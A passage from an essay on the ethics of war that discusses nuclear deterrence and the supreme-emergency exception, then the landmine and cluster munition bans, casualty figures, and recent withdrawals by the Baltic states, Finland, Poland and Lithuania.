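The International Court of Justice came close to recognising an emergency exception in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It found that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but said it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, which passed on the president's casting vote.

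Benbaji cites the passage as support for Statman's idea that people understand the exception as a form of self-defence. The court's wording differs from Walzer's version because it refers to the survival of a state, and a state can disappear without harm to its people. Czechoslovakia, for example, dissolved peacefully in 1993. Primoratz's distinction between a people and its government matters here, because a regime about to fall could easily claim that the state's survival was at stake.

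The court also said that states must never make civilians the object of attack. If that rule has no exception, the court left open only whether a state could use a nuclear weapon against a military target, such as a fleet or an invading army. That reading is closer to Bellamy's position than Walzer's. Bellamy thinks an emergency might permit small nuclear weapons against concentrations of troops, but never an attack on a city for its own sake.

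### Deterrence as a permanent emergency

Nuclear deterrence normally relies on a threat to destroy cities. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian, compared it to making drivers careful by tying babies to the bumpers of their cars. This would be a terrible way to prevent accidents even if nobody died on the roads. Walzer thinks the comparison fails in one respect, because the babies would suffer, while the people whom nuclear weapons threaten lead normal lives and hardly notice the threat.

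He thinks the wrong lies in the intention. A police force that promised to kill the family of every murderer would be acting immorally even if the threat worked so well that the police never had to kill anyone. Governments with nuclear weapons have likewise committed themselves to mass murder under certain conditions. Handing the decision to a computer would not change this, because the people who programmed it would have planned the killing.

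Walzer nevertheless thinks deterrence may be defensible for now. A country without nuclear weapons has no defence against an enemy willing to use them, and would have to surrender or live at that enemy's mercy. He writes that supreme emergency has become "a permanent condition". This justifies at most the threat to retaliate. Once an enemy has destroyed a country's cities, destroying the enemy's cities in return cannot prevent the disaster, so the exception gives no reason to do it.

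Ramsey wanted a deterrent that did not depend on an immoral threat. He proposed aiming only at military targets and letting the enemy see how many civilians would die as a side effect. Walzer replies that the plan relies on those deaths. If nuclear attacks on missile bases killed few civilians, the prospect of such attacks would not deter anyone in the way Ramsey needed. His strategy would fail if the enemy could evacuate its cities, whereas a tactical bomber attacking a factory would be glad if the people around it were away.

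Describing deterrence as an emergency stretches Walzer's first condition, that the danger be imminent. In 1940 it was imminent because Germany was winning the war. A nuclear attack is possible on any day, but on most days nobody expects one. If that counts as imminent, states can rely indefinitely on an exception that was tolerable because it was rare.

How long the risk lasts also matters. Britain's wager was supposed to last only until it found another way to win, but deterrence has to work every year. If the chance of failure were 1% a year, it would be about 40% over fifty years. A government might reasonably accept the yearly risk for a short time and still be wrong to accept it for decades. Walzer concludes that states have a duty to look for other ways to keep the peace and to take risks to end their reliance on deterrence. A government that makes no attempt to do without its nuclear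 threat cannot use his argument to defend it.

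## The bans on landmines and cluster munitions

Like a nuclear arsenal, a minefield can deter an enemy for years without killing a soldier. But a mine explodes without anyone deciding to fire it, under whoever steps on it, whether an invader now or a farmer twenty years later. Most governments have renounced antipersonnel mines, and more than half have renounced cluster munitions, which leave a similar danger behind. These bans are a good test of the arguments about ends and means because armies usually aim both weapons at soldiers, but most of the victims are civilians.

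### How the weapons harm civilians

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire. Small blast mines typically tear off part of the victim's leg, while mines that throw out metal fragments can kill several people at once. During a war, mines keep villagers from their wells and fields as effectively as they keep soldiers out. Afterwards, maps of the minefields may be missing or wrong, and refugees come home without knowing which paths are safe. Many Syrians returned after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 1,602 people in Syria in 2025, over 50% more than the year before.

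A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives called submunitions. According to UN News (2025), one attack can spread thousands of them, usually over hundreds of square metres. Most explode on landing and endanger everyone in the area. Those that fail to explode lie on the ground until somebody disturbs them, and children sometimes mistake them for toys. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) quotes Phongsavath Manitong, who lost an arm and his sight to a submunition in Laos when he was 16 and walking home from school, decades after American aircraft had stopped bombing the country.

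### What the treaties prohibit

Members of the 1997 mine treaty, often called the Ottawa Convention, promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines. They also may not make, stockpile or transfer them, or help anyone else to do so. UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* defines these mines as ones triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Mines built to explode under vehicles remain lawful. So does a charge that a soldier fires by remote control, because the soldier has to choose the target.

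Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time for clearance. Until the land is cleared, they must mark it and keep civilians out. The treaty allows no reservations. A member can leave on six months' notice, but one at war when the notice runs out stays bound until the war ends.

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), reproduced by the ICRC, bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic devices that destroy it or make it harmless if it fails to explode. The treaty says these features are meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the danger from unexploded submunitions. So the negotiators objected to wide scattering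 and duds, and allowed designs that avoid both. The mine treaty has no such exemption, even for mines that stop working after a few weeks.

The preambles also differ. The mine treaty appeals both to the rule that protects civilians and to the rule against unnecessary suffering, which makes sense for a weapon that so often causes its victims to lose a leg. The cluster treaty bases its ban mainly on the protection of civilians. Submunitions wound soldiers in much the same way as ordinary shells, so the rule against unnecessary suffering gives little reason to ban cluster munitions in particular.

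### What the casualty counts show

Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to the *Landmine Monitor 2026*, an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. MAG, a charity that clears mines, reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that 84% of the victims were civilians. Myanmar, where the army and the militias fighting it both lay mines, had 1,891 casualties, more than any other country.

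These numbers show that the harm is large, but they don't isolate the effect of antipersonnel mines, because they include people hurt by shells and bombs that failed to explode. The high share of civilians among the victims also doesn't show that mines are militarily useless. If a minefield deterred every invader, all its victims would be civilians, but the same could be true of a useless minefield in a place no army wanted to cross. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the enemy would have done without the mines, and casualty counts don't include that information.

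Casualty counts are better evidence of whether the ban has worked. By the Monitor's figures, annual casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999, when the treaty came into force, to about 3,500 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. Not all of the decline is due to the treaty, since some wars also ended in those years. But the treaty stopped most countries from laying new mines and committed them to clearing old ones, and both should reduce casualties.

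Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of the victims whose status was known were civilians. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties and unexploded submunitions caused 117. Even perfect fuses would have prevented only the 117, so the very low failure rates that manufacturers sometimes promise would not have prevented most of the casualties. However, a single year's count understates the harm from unexploded submunitions, because those fired in 2025 may still be killing people 50 years later.

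Mines do harm beyond deaths and injuries, because farmers cannot use a field even if people only suspect it is mined. Clearing land is slow and expensive. In 2025 governments and donors provided about $116 million to deal with cluster contamination in the treaty's member states, which declared 114 square kilometres safe. If all the money had been spent on that land, the work would have cost about a dollar per square metre. The money did not go where it would have saved the most people. Germany provided $33.2 million for work at home, where the only contaminated land is a military area closed to the public, while Chad lacked the money even to teach people about the danger.

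### How much antipersonnel mines help a defender

The main argument for mines is that they can save many more people than they harm by stopping an invasion. The best recent evidence comes from the summer of 2023, when deep Russian minefields helped stall Ukraine's counteroffensive in the south. Russia was the invader, but a country defending its own border could hope for the same effect.

However, much of that effect came from antitank mines, which the treaty permits. Antipersonnel mines add to it mainly by making it harder for engineers on foot to remove the antitank mines. A government that wants to justify antipersonnel mines by their results can count only the extra delay they cause.

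A study of 26 conflicts, published by the Red Cross in 1996, found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major role in deciding the outcome. Few individual weapons would pass that test, and mines might still delay an attack long enough for reinforcements to arrive, even if they never decide a war. The study is also thirty years old, and drones have since made it easier both to watch a border without mines and to kill soldiers whom mines have slowed down.

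Suppose a small country mines its border. The mines kill 5 civilians a year for 30 years, or 150 in all. An invasion would kill 20,000 people, and the mines reduce the chance of one over those 30 years from 2% to 1.5%. On average they save 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 lives, so an act-consequentialist who counts only deaths should oppose them.

Now suppose the government clears the minefield after 15 years, so the mines kill 75 people instead of 150. If they still save 100, the verdict changes and the government should lay them. If the government clears the minefield after 20 years, the mines kill as many people as they save.

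The reversal depends on when the danger of invasion arises. If it all comes in the first 15 years, clearing the mines after that gives up no protection. If it is spread evenly over the 30 years, clearing them halfway through loses half the protection, and the mines kill 75 people while saving 50. The argument therefore works with early clearance only if the threat ends before the mines are cleared. A government that still feared its neighbour after 15 years would have a good reason to delay clearing them.

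The verdict also depends heavily on an estimate that nobody can check, since no general can tell a 1.5% risk of invasion from a 1.7% risk. If the mines reduced the chance of invasion by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5, they would save 60 lives, and even the minefield that lasts 15 years would do more harm than good. If they reduced it by a full point, they would save 200 lives, and even the minefield that lasts 30 years would be justified.

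Other defenses may also protect the border. If ditches, antitank mines and drones would reduce the risk to 1.6% without killing any civilians, adding antipersonnel mines would reduce it by only another 0.1 points and save 20 lives. Even if they were cleared after 15 years, the antipersonnel mines would then do more harm than good. A fence makes the mines easier to justify. If it prevented more than a third of the civilian deaths, the minefield would do more good than harm over the full 30 years.

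The case for a ban is much stronger for rule-consequentialists, because a general permission to lay mines would also cover armies with no plan to clear them. But rule-consequentialists still have to count the lives that careful countries could have saved with mines.

### Is a mine always indiscriminate?

Deontologists can't object to mines in the way they object to terror bombing. The engineers who mine a border don't intend civilians to walk into the minefield, so any civilian deaths count as side effects under the doctrine of double effect. Opponents who want to rule out mines regardless of what the mines achieve need another reason.

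The usual objection to landmines is that they are indiscriminate. A rifleman who sees a child can hold his fire, but a mine explodes under a child's foot just as it does under a soldier's. On this view, laying a mine is like firing a gun at a place when you cannot know who will be there.

A defender of mines can reply that a shell in flight can't recognise a child either. The gunner and the engineer who lays a minefield both judge that the target is military and rely on that remaining true. The only difference is how long they have to rely on it. For the gunner it is the half minute before the shell lands, and he can reasonably be confident that no school party will arrive in that time. The engineer has to rely on it for as long as the mines stay live, which may be decades, and nobody can be confident about who will cross a field that far in the future.

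The objection is therefore very strong against unmarked mines on the path to a well, because the people who laid them did not know who would step on them. It is weak against fenced and guarded mines that go dead after a month, because the army may know as much about who will enter the minefield as a gunner knows about a target. Cluster munitions vary in the same way. Over a town they scatter explosives among soldiers and residents, while over a column of tanks in an empty desert they hit only soldiers, and the remaining objection is to the unexploded bomblets they leave behind.

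States had written this distinction into law before they banned mines altogether. A 1996 protocol to an older weapons treaty lets armies use long-lived antipersonnel mines only in areas they mark, fence and guard, and requires other antipersonnel mines to self-destruct or deactivate. Someone who objects to mines only because they are indiscriminate could be satisfied with that protocol.

Supporters of a complete ban can condemn many uses of mines simply as indiscriminate, but to condemn all of them they also need to argue that armies will not stick to the careful uses. This is plausible, since retreating troops lay mines in a hurry, guards leave their posts when shelling starts, and records burn. But it is an empirical claim about how people behave, and rule-consequentialists rely on it too.

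### Danger for people who gain nothing

Another objection is that the danger falls on a small group. Suppose the invented country has 2 million people and all the mines' victims come from a border district of 10,000. Over 15 years, each resident there has a 75 in 10,000 chance of being killed by a mine, or 0.75%. The mines save 100 of the 2 million people on average, which lowers the average citizen's chance of dying in an invasion by 0.005 percentage points. People in the district therefore face 150 times as much risk from the mines as the mines remove for the average citizen.

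Border districts usually suffer most in an invasion, so their residents probably gain more than average from the mines' protection. But even if they gained ten times the average, the mines would still add 15 times as much danger to their lives as they removed. Everyone who lives beside the minefield therefore has reason to object to it, even though it saves more people than it kills. In McMahan's case of the 100 prisoners, by contrast, the rescue improved the chances of survival of everyone it put at risk.

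The government may still be justified in laying the mines. States also ask conscripts to accept much more danger than other citizens, and someone has to live near the border. But because the district bears more of the danger, the rest of the country owes it fences, compensation and quick clearance, and 25 lives saved overall may be too few to justify such an unequal burden.

The objection is much stronger when an army leaves explosives in somebody else's country. Farmers in Laos still die from submunitions that American aircraft dropped before many of them were born. Whatever American leaders hoped to achieve does not help these farmers now. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, wrote in the foreword to its edition of the cluster munitions treaty that those who fight "can no longer walk away from the long-term consequences" of their weapons. Even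 people who reject the bans could accept this principle, which would require armies to pay for clearing unexploded weapons that they were entitled to use.

The complaint about unfair risk therefore applies differently to a country that mines its own border with its parliament's approval than to one that scatters bomblets abroad. Neither treaty makes this distinction. Supporters of the treaties can defend leaving it out because borders move during wars and children born after the parliament's vote did not consent to the risk.

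### Why five states left the mine treaty

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty, and Finland later decided to leave too. According to MAG, the three Baltic states withdrew on 27 December 2025, and Finland was due to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), the four ministers said that Russia's aggression had made the region much less safe. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" and to show that they could use "every necessary measure". The wish for flexibility explains why a government might dislike being bound by a treaty, but it would count equally against the ban on poison gas, so the case for leaving the landmine treaty needs evidence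 about mines in particular.

The governments' formal notices are more specific. In the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), the Lithuanian president argues that mines would help the army "effectively restrict enemy invasion and movement" and would strengthen deterrence. He also expects them to put "psychological pressure" on enemy troops, causing fatigue and poor discipline. This psychological effect should not count as a benefit by the reasoning of the St Petersburg Declaration.

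Latvia's foreign minister writes in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) that mines, together with other weapons, strengthen the country's defences in a way that "cannot be replaced by alternative solutions". Latvia has to show that antipersonnel mines pass the test of necessity, and they do if this claim is true. But the minister names no alternatives in the notice and does not explain why they would fall short.

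Estonia calls its withdrawal "a limited and proportionate response" in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), based on "the assumption" that antipersonnel mines, combined with other weapons, could do a lot to hold back an invasion. Proportionality depends on how much good the mines would do, and Estonia is unusually frank that it is assuming the answer. In its defence, no government can test a border minefield without an invasion, and it would be too late to start preparing once one had begun.

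Finland gives the shortest explanation. According to the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), the country must be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare" and wants mines available for its defence. A long war might well make mines more useful, but it would also delay clearance and allow more time for minefield maps to be lost.

Lithuania points out that staying in the treaty would not keep its land free of mines, because Russia has never joined and has used them extensively in Ukraine. But Lithuania's own mines would add to Russia's, so the argument works only if Lithuania's mines would help keep the Russian army out.

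Estonia and Lithuania both describe Russia as an "existential threat", which sounds like Walzer's supreme emergency. But they don't need his exception, because they are not proposing to aim at civilians. All five states can also say that they left the treaty lawfully, in peacetime and with the required notice.

Lithuania promises to protect civilians with fences, signs, warnings and military patrols, to record where its mines are, and to start clearing them "without delay" once active hostilities end. These are the conditions under which the hypothetical minefield did more good than harm, and they largely answer the objection that mines are indiscriminate. But these promises are easiest to keep in peacetime, because an army retreating under fire may be unable to guard its fences or hand over its maps. The scale also matters. The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention*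 reports that a Lithuanian deputy defence minister spoke of ordering tens of thousands of antipersonnel mines or more.

Campaigners doubt that good intentions will be enough. Mark Hiznay, an editor of the Landmine Monitor, says that if the five states use mines, clearing the land "can take decades and enormous resources" (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor press release, 2025). MAG accepts that Russia's neighbours have legitimate fears, but regrets the withdrawals and asks the Baltic states to keep observing the treaty's standards after leaving it. The ICRC's *These weapons belong in the past* says mines and other leftover explosives "leave scars that last for decades".

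These replies make a strong case about the harm that mines do but contain less about how else a small country could hold off a much larger army. A full answer to the Baltic governments would have to compare antipersonnel mines with the other defences they could buy for the same money.

The five departures could also encourage other states to leave, and a rule-consequentialist should count that risk against the decision to withdraw. So far there has been no mass withdrawal. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined, and the treaty still has 162 members. But the new members do not face a threat from Russia, and the departures suggest that some states will keep the ban only while they feel safe.

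### Ukraine's suspension

A member of the mine treaty cannot leave it while at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Its government argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally since it joined in peacetime, and that the ban gave an unfair advantage to Russia, which lays mines freely. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls the attempted suspension unlawful and describes Ukraine's use of antipersonnel mines as a grave breach.

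The legal objection is hard to answer. The treaty forbids members to leave during a war because that is when they will most want to. If an invasion were enough to suspend the treaty, this rule would achieve nothing, and the promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapons would have an exception for any member that was invaded.

Ukraine's moral argument is better than its legal one, and in one respect better than that of the five states that left, because Ukraine has already been invaded and they may never be. Its leaders have to estimate how many soldiers and towns the mines would save, but not whether mines would cut the chance of an invasion from 2% to 1.5%. Most of the people at risk from its mines are also its own citizens, who gain if the defence holds. But the mines still endanger those citizens, including children, regardless of Russia's violations.

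### Cluster munitions for Lithuania and Ukraine

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Laurynas Kasčiūnas, defence minister when parliament voted to leave, said that Russia was using every kind of conventional weapon in Ukraine. He thought it was a mistake for a country preparing to defend itself to announce which weapons it would not use. This is again an argument for freedom of choice. It has some force as a point about deterrence, since an attacker would have to prepare for more weapons, but it doesn't explain why cluster munitions would protect Lithuania better than other artillery.

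Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the Cluster Munition Coalition, replies that the treaty "keeps delivering results", though its gains are not secure. No member is confirmed to have used the weapon since joining, but states that expect to need cluster munitions tend not to join, which weakens this evidence. The destruction of stockpiles is more convincing, because 42 members have together destroyed 179 million submunitions. If armies had fired them all and 5% had failed to explode, about 9 million duds would have remained.

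In July 2023 the United States decided to send cluster shells to Ukraine. Neither country had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, admitted that duds would endanger civilians. He said there was also "a massive risk of civilian harm" if Russian troops took more territory because Ukraine had run short of artillery ammunition. Ukraine promised not to fire the shells into cities, to record where it used them and to clear the land afterwards.

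This consequentialist argument is more careful than Truman's because it includes foreign civilians on both sides of the comparison. It also has an answer to the objection that the weapons endanger people who gain nothing from them, since Ukrainians would both bear the risk and benefit. It is most open to challenge on whether there were alternatives. The United States could not supply enough ordinary shells that summer, but Anscombe would have asked why it had not started making them sooner.

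The Pentagon said that no more than 2.35% of the submunitions would fail. One common type of American artillery shell holds 88 of them, so at that rate each shell would leave about two duds. If Ukraine fired 100,000 such shells, about 207,000 live submunitions would remain, and if one in a thousand eventually killed someone, 207 people would die. If 10% failed, as is plausible in mud or soft snow, there would be 880,000 duds and 880 deaths, and the shells would have to save more than four times as many lives to be worth firing as they would at the Pentagon's rate.

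The transfers also put pressure on countries that did join. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress about a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Turkey, through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria belongs to the cluster treaty, which forbids its members from helping anyone acquire these weapons. If the delivery goes ahead, the Bulgarian government will have to decide whether to stop Bulgarian companies from taking part, even if it agrees that the munitions would save Ukrainian lives.
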